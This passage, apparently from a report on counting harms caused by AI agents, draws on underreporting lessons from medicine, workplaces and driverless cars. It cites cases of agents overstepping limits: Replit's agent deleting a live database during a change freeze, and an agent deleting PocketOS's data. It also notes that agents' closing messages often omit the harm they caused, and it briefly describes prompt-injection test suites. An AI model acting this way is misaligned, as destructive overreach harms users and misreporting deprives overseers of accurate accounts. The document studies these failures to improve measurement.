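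The private log is also incomplete. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did not record small mistakes that a quick correction in the chat had fixed. The log also excludes dangerous commands that a safeguard stopped. In 74 recorded sessions, a program that checked commands blocked 13 of 19 attempts to delete folders and their contents. Some of those deletions may have been legitimate, so the 13 blocked commands are not a count of prevented harms.

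### What the databases are good for

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Agent Incident Registry contains 77 records of realized harm in which an agent acted without an attacker's involvement. If the labels are correct, at least 77 such events have occurred, since any missing from the registry would only add to the total.

Incomplete databases are also much better at revealing kinds of failure than at measuring how often they happen. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds, such as agents going beyond what users thought they had delegated. The 23 incidents their search missed each fitted one of those 12. The search left out perhaps a quarter of the relevant records, but this had little effect on the list. Failures that never become public could still include other kinds, especially errors that nobody notices.

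Researchers can then turn the cases into tests. ROGUE-AI relied on this kind of record to rebuild reported incidents and run current models in them. Kumar and colleagues are using their registry to suggest scenarios for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an agent fail.

Databases can also expose gaps in existing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests that combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. In each test, an attacker has hidden an instruction in text that the agent reads. But the registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. An agent could resist every attack in InjecAgent and still fail the way Replit's agent did when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

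To cover such failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the agent's workload, permissions and chances of recovery without adding any malicious text.

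## What underreporting in other safety statistics teaches

Nobody has measured what share of agent failures gets into a public database or a company's own records. Researchers in medicine, workplace safety and road safety have measured the equivalent share many times. They search for harmful events more thoroughly than routine reporting does, then check how many of those events are in the routine reports. This estimates the capture probability, the chance that an event of a given kind is counted. If a thorough search finds 200 injuries and 30 of them are in the official log, the log's capture probability is about 15 percent. The true figure may be lower, because even a thorough search misses some injuries.

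### Hospital charts and staff reports

Most US hospitals ask their staff to report harm to patients. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) used the records of 795 adults who stayed at three large hospitals in October 2004 to test how well this works. All three had well-established safety programmes.

The study compared staff reports with software that screens the codes in discharge records for signs of harm, and with the Global Trigger Tool. In the latter, trained reviewers search each patient's chart for "triggers", such as an antidote, an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a drug. Triggers are possible signs of harm that the reviewers then investigate, and a doctor has to approve their findings.

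| Method | Harmful events found | Events in the two most severe categories |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review with triggers | 354 | 18 |
| Automatic screening of discharge codes | 35 | 4 |
| Staff reports | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 22 |

Eight of the 22 most severe events were deaths, and staff had reported none of them.

The three counts add up to exactly 393, which is odd, because a good chart review should find many of the same events as the other methods. Classen and colleagues may have credited each event to only one method, in which case staff could have reported more than the four events credited to them. But a separate team also reviewed every available record for the patients at one of the hospitals. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had been harmed, and staff reports identified none.

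Classen and colleagues found harm in 33.2 percent of admissions, while older studies had found it in 3.9 percent in New York and 2.7 percent in Utah and Colorado. Classen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to definitions. They counted any unintended injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, even if it was not preventable or caused no major disability. The mildest category, temporary harm that needed some intervention, contains 227 of their 393 events, so leaving it out would have reduced the count to 166.

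The institute that developed the trigger tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. The US government has since also found large gaps in hospitals' reports, though smaller than those the study found.

### What hospitals missed in 2008 and 2018

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits federal health programmes. It has twice drawn a random sample of patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and had nurses and doctors search their records for harm. Each time, it then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded each event. The first report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), covers patients discharged in October 2008. The second, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, covers patients discharged in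 October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives detailed figures from the second report.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harmful events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
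| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | None listed | 16% |
| Records that counted as capture | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting or other surveillance systems |

Hospitals captured a larger share of events in the later study, but the improvement was probably smaller than the fall in missed events from 86 to 49 percent suggests. The later study added a category for unclear cases and explicitly counted other surveillance systems. Hospitals had found most of the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, so the 35 percent capture rate does not measure how often nurses or doctors filed reports. The earlier study may also have underestimated capture, because hospitals were answering two years after the events and had legal reasons to withhold documents.

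Narrow definitions of harm explain many of the missed events. In the 2008 sample, hospital administrators thought that staff had not considered 62 percent of all the events reportable. The most common reasons were that no error was apparent, that the harm was an expected side effect, and that the harm was small or staff had corrected it. In the 2018 sample, staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and recording another 18 percent was not standard practice at the hospital. Several hospitals required disclosure only for serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, so their records could omit less serious harm and still be complete under their own rules.

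Definitions explain only part of the underreporting. Administrators said that another 25 percent of the events in the 2008 sample went unreported even though staff commonly reported events of that kind. If staff had reported all of these, the share of events captured would have risen from 14 percent to only 38 percent.

Many events that hospitals capture are not reported outside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body. The hospitals reported five of these, and two of the ten they did not report had contributed to patients' deaths. Hospitals also voluntarily reported seven other events to outside organisations. A researcher who relied on outside reports, other than those made to confidential patient-safety organisations,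 would therefore have seen 12 of the original 266 events, or about 4.5 percent.

### Reports of drug reactions

Drug regulators ask doctors, nurses and pharmacists to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the results of a more intensive search. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported.

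The middle half of the studies found that between 82 and 98 percent of reactions went unreported, a range wide enough to make a large difference when correcting a count. A regulator with 1,000 reports could infer that there had been about 5,600 reactions using the lower rate, or 50,000 using the higher one.

Reporting varies widely even for dangerous reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a more recent review, describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4 percent of 674 cases over six years had reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 percent of 81 severe skin reactions. A capture probability measured in one place can be badly wrong for another, even for similar harms.

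### Workplaces, roads and aviation

US statistics on workplace injuries come largely from logs that employers keep. Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the Michigan cases in the national survey for 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other state records. The survey missed 61 percent of the injuries and illnesses. When the researchers also estimated the cases missing from every database, the share it missed rose to as much as 68 percent. Some of the gap may come from differences in which workers and injuries each database covers.

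Crashes leave more visible evidence, but many still go unreported. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., 2023), produced for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimates that police receive no report of about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and about 32 percent of those that injure someone. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers have to adjust for these missing crashes.

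NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others to discover hazards. NASA removes the reporters' names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Even so, NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem can't show how common it is. If the system receives 800 reports of different planes leaving their assigned altitude, at least 800 such events occurred, but the true number could be 1,000 or 100,000.

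### Why people do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health workers do not report drug reactions. The table shows some of the reasons, how many studies mentioned each one, and the average share of respondents who gave it.

| Reason | Studies | Average share of respondents |
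|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report or how | 56 | 37.8% |
| Lack of time, interest or motivation | 55 | 33.3% |
| Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 | 26.9% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 22 | 34.4% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% |

Fear of legal trouble came up less often than ignorance and lack of effort. These reasons are self-reported, though, and it is easier to admit being busy than being afraid. None of the 65 studies described the people who declined to answer, and they may have been the least willing to report anything.

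Surveys also cannot detect harm that the respondents never recognised. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on How to Improve Reporting*, 55 of the 132 respondents had never reported a reaction, and 43 of those 55 said they would have reported one if they had noticed it. Those 43 may have answered truthfully and still have missed many reactions.

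Organisations have a further reason not to report incidents when others judge them by how many they report. US nursing homes must record residents' serious falls in assessments that the government uses to publish each home's fall rate. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared these assessments with hospital bills. The homes left out 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with a major injury. HHS OIG's earlier *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls With Major Injury* found a similar result for companies that provide care in people's homes.

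Nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out almost two-thirds of the falls, while those with the highest rates had left out about one-third. One home had reported 3 of its 13 falls. Its published rate was 1.3 percent, compared with a national average of 3.4 percent, and it had the top rating of five stars.

The pattern does not prove that homes hid falls on purpose, and HHS OIG did not investigate why they failed to report them. It found more omissions at for-profit homes (45 percent) than at government-owned ones (33 percent), which is consistent with a financial motive. But five-star homes left out 45 percent and one-star homes 43 percent, so omissions had little connection with the overall rating. Whatever the reason, leaving out more falls lowers a home's published rate. If two equally safe homes each have six serious falls per 100 residents, and one reports two of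 them while the other reports four, their published rates will be 2 and 4 percent.

In the hospital study's 2008 sample, by contrast, staff had reported every patient fall to their hospital's internal system. They had received training on falls, and the internal reports did not set a public score. The two groups of falls differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of public ratings. It does suggest that staff can recognise falls easily enough when they know that someone wants to hear about them.

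### Serious harm is easier to count, but not always

More severe events are usually more likely to be reported. By the road estimates above, police learn of 40 percent of crashes that only damage property and 68 percent of those that injure someone. Hazell and Shakir found that the median share of drug reactions reported in general practice was 5 percent for all reactions and 20 percent for the more serious ones.

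Hospitals are an exception, because they don't seem to report severe harm more often than other harm. In hospital studies of serious drug reactions, the median share reported was only 5 percent. In the 2008 sample, staff had reported 14 percent of all events and 11 percent (two of 18) of those that ended in permanent disability or death. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe harm in the 2018 sample.

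This is probably because a serious event is easy to count only if people can see what caused it. A badly damaged car has plainly been in a crash, but when a very ill patient dies of an infection caught in hospital, staff may attribute the death to the original illness. According to Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals found 20 percent of the missed events hard to distinguish from underlying disease.

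Agents can also cause severe harm that is hard to trace. If an agent slowly corrupts a company's customer records, the company may lose a lot of money and blame its old software. Even counts of severe harm may therefore be incomplete.

When serious events are more likely to be reported than minor ones, the reported events are more severe on average than all events. Suppose agents cause 1,000 minor failures and 50 serious ones, and people report 5 percent of the minor failures and 20 percent of the serious ones. The reports will include 50 minor failures and ten serious ones, so serious failures will make up 17 percent of reports but only 5 percent of all failures.

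### Why more reports can mean better reporting

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the capture probability, the chance that an event is reported. If harmful events fall from 1,000 to 800 in a year while the capture probability rises from 10 to 20 percent, reports will increase from 100 to 160. A manager who looked only at the reports would think harm had increased by 60 percent, when it had fallen by 20 percent.

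The two hospital samples are close to a real example. Reviewers found almost the same rate of harmful events in both years, 38.7 per 100 patients in 2008 and 38.8 in 2018, but the number that hospitals had captured rose from about five per 100 patients to about 14. Someone with only the hospitals' records could have concluded that care had become more than twice as dangerous. Part of the rise in captured events comes from the wider range of systems in the later study, which is another common reason for counts to grow.

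Ten of the 34 hospital administrators HHS OIG interviewed for the first study said their data could be hard to interpret, for example because more reports of one type of event might mean either more events or better reporting.

A company that makes it easier to report an agent's mistakes should likewise expect its count to rise at first, and it will discourage reporting if it treats the rise as a failure. But more harm would also raise the count, so the company cannot assume that a rise is good news. The best way to tell the difference is to repeat the same thorough search each year on a fresh random sample of the agent's work. The mix of reports also gives a hint. If reports of trivial mistakes triple while reports of lost databases stay level, people are probably reporting a larger share of the trivial mistakes. If both triple, the agents may well be doing more damage.

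### Estimating what two sources missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many events are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Researchers who study injuries use two lists of events instead of two catches.

Suppose a company's staff report 40 cases in which an agent harmed a customer, and customers complain about 30. Twelve cases are on both lists. The estimate takes four steps:

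1. Of the 30 cases that customers complained about, staff had reported 12, or 40 percent.
2. If staff are equally likely to report a case whether or not the customer complains, they reported about 40 percent of all cases.
3. Their 40 reports are then 40 percent of the total, so the total is 40 / 0.40 = 100.
4. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different cases, so about 42 are on neither.

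The same calculation as a formula is:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

| | Staff reported it | Staff did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer complained | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Customer did not complain | 28 | 42 (estimated) | 70 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. With only 12 cases in common, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 130.

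The larger uncertainty comes from the second step, which assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other. This assumption is often wrong. An obvious failure attracts both complaints and staff reports, and a complaint may prompt an employee to file a report. Either effect puts more cases on both lists and makes the estimate too low. If people send a problem to one place or the other but seldom to both, fewer cases overlap and the estimate is too high. The next table keeps the lists at 40 and 30 cases and changes only the overlap.

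| Cases on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated to be on neither list |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 136 |
| 12 | 100 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 |

Harm that nobody can see is the worst case. If the agent also made 100 errors that neither staff nor customers could notice, the lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 200.

The researchers also need to match the cases correctly. If a customer complains about "missing invoices" and an engineer reports a "failed migration", it may not be obvious that they mean the same event. Overlooking three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133. Both lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of harm. A complaint about a price increase, for example, would inflate the total if left on the list.

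Rosenman and colleagues used a version of this method for workplace injuries. An injury in an employer's log is probably more likely to lead to a compensation claim, since the employer already accepts that it happened at work. If so, their estimate that 68 percent of injuries were missing was too low.

Public AI incident databases are a poor source for estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found six incidents in common between 20 records in one database and 16 in another, which would imply a total of only about 53. Both databases draw heavily on the news, so this estimate cannot account for failures that journalists never hear about.

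A company can largely avoid the problem of independence by making one of its lists a random sample. Suppose reviewers check a randomly chosen 30 percent of an agent's sessions and find 30 harmful ones. Staff had already reported 12 of them, so staff reports capture about 40 percent of harmful sessions. Because the sample is random, obvious failures are no more likely than hidden ones to be in it. The reviewers must still be able to recognise the hidden ones, and they should not know which sessions staff have reported.

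### Which lessons apply to agents

Researchers should not use underreporting rates from other fields to correct a count of agent harms. Multiplying reported agent failures by 17 because 94 percent of drug reactions go unreported would give a precise-looking number with no basis. Even within medicine, the share of events reported ranges from almost none to more than two-thirds.

The reasons for not reporting are more likely to carry over. Hospital staff often filed no report because they saw no error. Similarly, an engineer who thinks broad permissions caused a deletion may not record it as an agent incident. Staff also ignored harm that was common or had been corrected, and people who work with coding agents every day could easily come to see a restored file as routine. A written list of reportable events would help with both problems. It could include every deletion of live data and every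 exposure of private records, regardless of who was at fault or whether the damage was repaired.

Trigger tools also have a natural equivalent in software. Instead of asking people to remember failures, a company could search for the traces that failures leave:

- someone restores a database from a backup
- an engineer reverses an agent's change within a day
- someone suddenly cancels an access token
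- a customer receives a corrected invoice or a second refund

Many of these events will be harmless, just as many abnormal laboratory results are. Reviewers could use them to decide which sessions to read first. The company would still need to review a random sample of the remaining sessions to estimate how much harm occurs without a trigger.

In some ways, agents should be much easier to study than hospitals. A hospital chart contains what busy people wrote down, often hours later, and Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who read records. An agent's log can contain every command with its exact time, and software can search millions of sessions, while the hospital reviewers had to read charts one at a time. A program can also file reports automatically, which removes the effort that keeps many doctors from reporting. The program should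 use the log and the state of the data, because agents' closing messages often leave out the harm they have done.

Logs have gaps too. A log can show that an agent sent a $50 refund without showing that the customer was owed $500. It usually omits the hours the customer spent sorting out the mistake. Companies also delete old logs, sometimes before anyone has noticed an error whose effects appear slowly.

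The most important difference between nursing home falls and harm from AI agents is who has access to the evidence. HHS OIG could count the unreported falls because hospitals had billed the government for treating them, and the nursing homes did not control those bills. An agent's log usually belongs to the company that runs the agent, which decides whether to search it, who may read it and whether to publish the result. That company may have the same reasons as a nursing home to prefer a low count.

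Outsiders therefore need a second record that the company doesn't control. For a deleted database, the cloud provider may have one, as Railway did when an agent deleted PocketOS's data. For wrong refunds, customers' payment records could serve. Where no such record exists, an auditor could check a random sample of the company's logs, provided the auditor draws the sample rather than the company.

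## What the harms are divided by

To calculate a harm rate, a company has to divide the number of harms its agents caused by some measure of exposure. Suppose 2,000 people use a company's agent in one month. They run 20,000 sessions, in which the agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls (single actions) and causes ten harms.

| Exposure | Harm rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tool calls | 0.001% | How often does a single action do harm? |
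| 20,000 sessions | 0.05% | How likely is harm when someone gives the agent a job? |
| 2,000 users | 0.5% | How likely is a user to suffer harm in a month? |

The rates differ by a factor of 500, and all of them are correct. The last one assumes that the ten harms affected ten different people. If one user suffered all ten, only 0.05 percent of users would have been harmed. The rate per user also depends on the length of the period. If the same people used the agent at the same pace for a year, the rates per call and per session would stay the same, but up to 6 percent of users would be harmed.

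The harm rate per tool call is easy to lower without making an agent safer. If an update makes the agent read files in smaller pieces and doubles its calls, the rate halves even though users suffer the same number of harms. The rate can also distort comparisons between groups of users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code takes about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts. If both groups suffered equal harm per prompt, the experts' rate per action would be less than half the novices'.

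Sessions vary too, and the mix changes over time. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14 to 21 percent. If the agent did harm in 1 of every 1,000 of those sessions and 1 of every 10,000 others, this shift alone would raise the overall harm rate by 28 percent, from 2.26 to 2.89 per 10,000 sessions.

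Comparing agents with people requires a unit that both share. People do not make tool calls, and counting their typed commands instead would be misleading. An engineer might fix a bug with ten commands while an agent uses 200. If both caused one harm per 1,000 bugs fixed, the agent's harm rate per command would be 20 times lower. A completed task or a released software change is a fairer unit, provided the work is similar. If managers give agents the easy bugs and keep the hard ones for engineers, even the rate per bug will favour the agents.

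### Anthropic's tool-call study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. Claude labelled each call from its context and judged 0.8 percent of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to have a human involved in some way.

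The 0.8 percent counts irreversible calls, whether or not they caused harm. There were about 8,000 of them, and most may have done what the customer wanted. If one in 1,000 went wrong, the sample would contain eight harms from irreversible calls, and if one in 100 did, it would contain 80. Reversible actions can also do harm, as the PocketOS deletion did.

A model's labels are especially uncertain for rare events. If Claude correctly labelled every irreversible call but mislabelled 0.5 percent of the reversible ones, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls labelled irreversible would be reversible. Anthropic checked its classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented staff from reading the customers' calls.

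Anthropic could not reliably group the calls into sessions, so nobody can convert the 0.8 percent into a share of sessions that include an irreversible call. If every session had 40 calls, and each call independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, 27 percent of sessions would include at least one. The real share could be much lower if a few agents, such as those that send emails all day, make most of the irreversible calls.

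Long workflows are also overrepresented, because a coding agent that makes 200 calls is 40 times as likely to contribute a given call to the sample as a customer-service agent that makes five. If each agent takes one irreversible action, only about 1 percent of their combined calls are irreversible, even though both jobs include such an action. Anthropic also could not separate real use from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of calls appeared to be security evaluations, in which a mistake would harm nobody.

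The company's June report uses sessions instead, covering about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by about ten actions. Sessions are a more useful denominator for a user who wants to know the risk of a job. But the report measures whether sessions succeeded, and Anthropic could not see what happened afterwards, such as whether code from a successful session later broke a website. The report also leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which are a substantial share of use and may be where mistakes are least likely to be caught in time.

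### Failures per software change

Software teams often measure their change failure rate, which is the share of released changes that cause a failure someone has to repair, for instance by reversing the change or releasing an urgent fix. The rate depends on what a team counts as one change. When a team releases 20 changes together and one of them breaks the service, its rate is 5 percent if it counts each change separately and 100 percent if it counts the release as one change.

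Companies' release records are mostly private, so researchers use open-source projects instead. There, a programmer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, and someone merges it into the shared code if it is acceptable. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared five coding agents with people on popular GitHub projects over the same months of 2025, checking whether merged changes needed fixing within 30 days.

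They first looked for later fixes that edited at least one of the same files. Many such fixes are unrelated to the earlier change, so they then used an AI model to decide whether each one repaired something the change had introduced. A researcher rechecked a sample and found that the model was right about 90 percent of the fixes it had identified as such repairs.

| | Agents | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
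| Merged changes | 2,012 | 4,063 | |
| Followed by a fix to the same files | 20.9% | 14.7% | 1.4 |
| Followed by a verified repair | 3.68% | 2.34% | 1.6 |

The choice of definition changes the agents' rate almost sixfold but has little effect on how they compare with people. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. This is fairly good evidence that agents' changes needed repair more often in 2025, though the size of the difference is uncertain. The agents in the study date from July 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

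A repair is also only a rough substitute for a failure in use. It may correct a trivial error that no user would have met. The study misses any serious bug that nobody found within 30 days and any repair made without a pull request.

Part of the gap may come from how little people review agents' work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If engineers reviewed them more carefully, fewer changes might need repair. The higher rate is still the right one for a company that plans to use agents with equally little review.

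The size of changes also matters. In the same project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits (saved steps in the work) had about six times the odds of needing a verified repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite other research which found that agents' pull requests are usually smaller than people's. If so, agents would compare even worse with people per line of code than per change.

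Another possible measure is how long new code lasts. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, analysed 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. Later changes removed 7.33 percent of the functions and classes (named building blocks of a program) that agents had added and 4.10 percent of those that people had added. The median time to removal was three days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Removal can mean that the code was faulty, that it was temporary, or that someone reorganised the program. Another study, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, found that agents' code was modified less often than people's, but that the modifications were more often corrections.

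Rejected pull requests are a worse measure of failure, because users never receive the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that project maintainers accepted 91.0 percent of people's pull requests and a smaller share of agents'. Most rejections were for reasons other than faulty code. For example, another developer had already made the change, or the pull request had been submitted only as a test.

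Small samples make it hard to rank the agents. In the longer period for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues give separate results, 5.5 percent of the 2,049 changes by OpenAI's Codex needed a verified repair, compared with 3.2 percent for Claude Code. But the Claude Code figure is based on two repairs among 63 changes, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 11 percent.

### When no harm has happened yet

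A company that has just started using an agent may have no harms to count. The measured harm rate is then zero, whatever the exposure, but the true rate could be higher. By the rule of three, if no events happen in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be before a record without harm became implausible. If the trials are independent, the chance of no harm in *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives:

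1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
3. For a small rate, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 sessions without a harmful deletion, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.3 percent. If the company then expanded to a million sessions a year, it could have up to 3,000 harmful deletions a year. To lower the upper bound to one in 100,000 sessions, the company would need about 300,000 sessions without a harmful deletion.

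The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed each harm. If staff notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also applies only to similar future work. A thousand harmless sessions on a test system do not show much about the risk of letting the agent alter a live system.

### Crash reports and miles driven

Driverless cars are among the AI systems with the best records of exposure, because a car's computer records every mile.

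In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on June 16, 2025 and run until April 2028. They define a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash counts if the automated system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

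For a driverless car, the company must report a crash within five days if any of the following happens:

- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- an airbag inflates in any vehicle
- a truck has to tow a vehicle away

Other crashes go into a monthly report if they cause more than $1,000 in damage. Less costly crashes are included only if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

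The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. If another driver hits a stopped driverless car and causes $600 in damage, the company no longer has to report the crash, but it must still report it if the driverless car hit the other one. Reports could therefore fall after June 2025 even if driving does not improve. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, criticised the new order for no longer requiring some reports and for not doing enough about companies that underreport.

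NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, and NHTSA warns that the published counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. The driverless-taxi company Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so the best-known harm rates for driverless cars are Waymo's.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

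Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, they had about 180 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

To make the rates comparable, Waymo matches its own records with police data in several ways:

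- **Outcome.** It compares crashes with the same result, such as any reported injury, an inflated airbag, or a serious injury or death.
- **Roads.** It uses human crashes and mileage from the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most.
- **Unreported crashes.** It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent that police never hear about. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.
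- **Contact.** It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data normally omit vehicles that were not hit.

Even without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate, which would be about 2.56. The rule about contact makes the comparison fairer but excludes some crashes that Waymo cars may have caused. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash is not counted in Waymo's rate, even if the stop caused it.

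Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If an analyst used the one-in-200 figure for human drivers, a driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as they are. Police data for the whole US in 2022 give 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

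The 82 percent is an average of results that vary by city and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90 percent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were 48 percent below it. If Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Los Angeles, the average reduction could fall even if its cars drove as well as before in every city.

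Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which corresponds to about three crashes instead of 58. In three of its cities there were none, so the rule of three applies:

| City | Miles (millions) | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
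| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in all three cities, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. In Los Angeles, the upper bound is far below the human rate. Austin is borderline, because Waymo's slightly stricter type of interval would give a bound of about 3.7/*n*, or 0.175. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none by chance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

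### Independent criticism and Waymo's replies

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

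Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes, while IIHS removed driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. The two methods gave almost the same reduction in injury crashes, which makes it less likely that either adjustment produced the result. But both depend on crash reports that companies submitted and on mileage that Waymo supplied.

The IIHS analysis also shows that crash rates depend heavily on the severity threshold for counting a crash. IIHS judged only 22 percent of 736 public-road crashes involving automated cars from Waymo and other companies serious enough for a typical driver to report. Comparing all 736 with police statistics would have overstated the companies' crash rate by a factor of more than four.

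Results for individual cities were less consistent. IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. It mainly criticized the federal data. Researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and they could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies had not published their mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

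Some analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo answers part of this objection by comparing its cars with people driving in the same areas. The result still cannot be applied to rural roads or snow, which Waymo's data do not cover.

Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are. It also cites a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, which looked at insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so a comparison with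 them is much harder.

Waymo's mileage also combines many versions of its software. Waymo explains that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons. A company that replaces the model behind its coding agent every few months has the same problem. It can pool sessions from all its models to get a precise average harm rate, but that average may not describe the current model.

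### Freeway events without a collision

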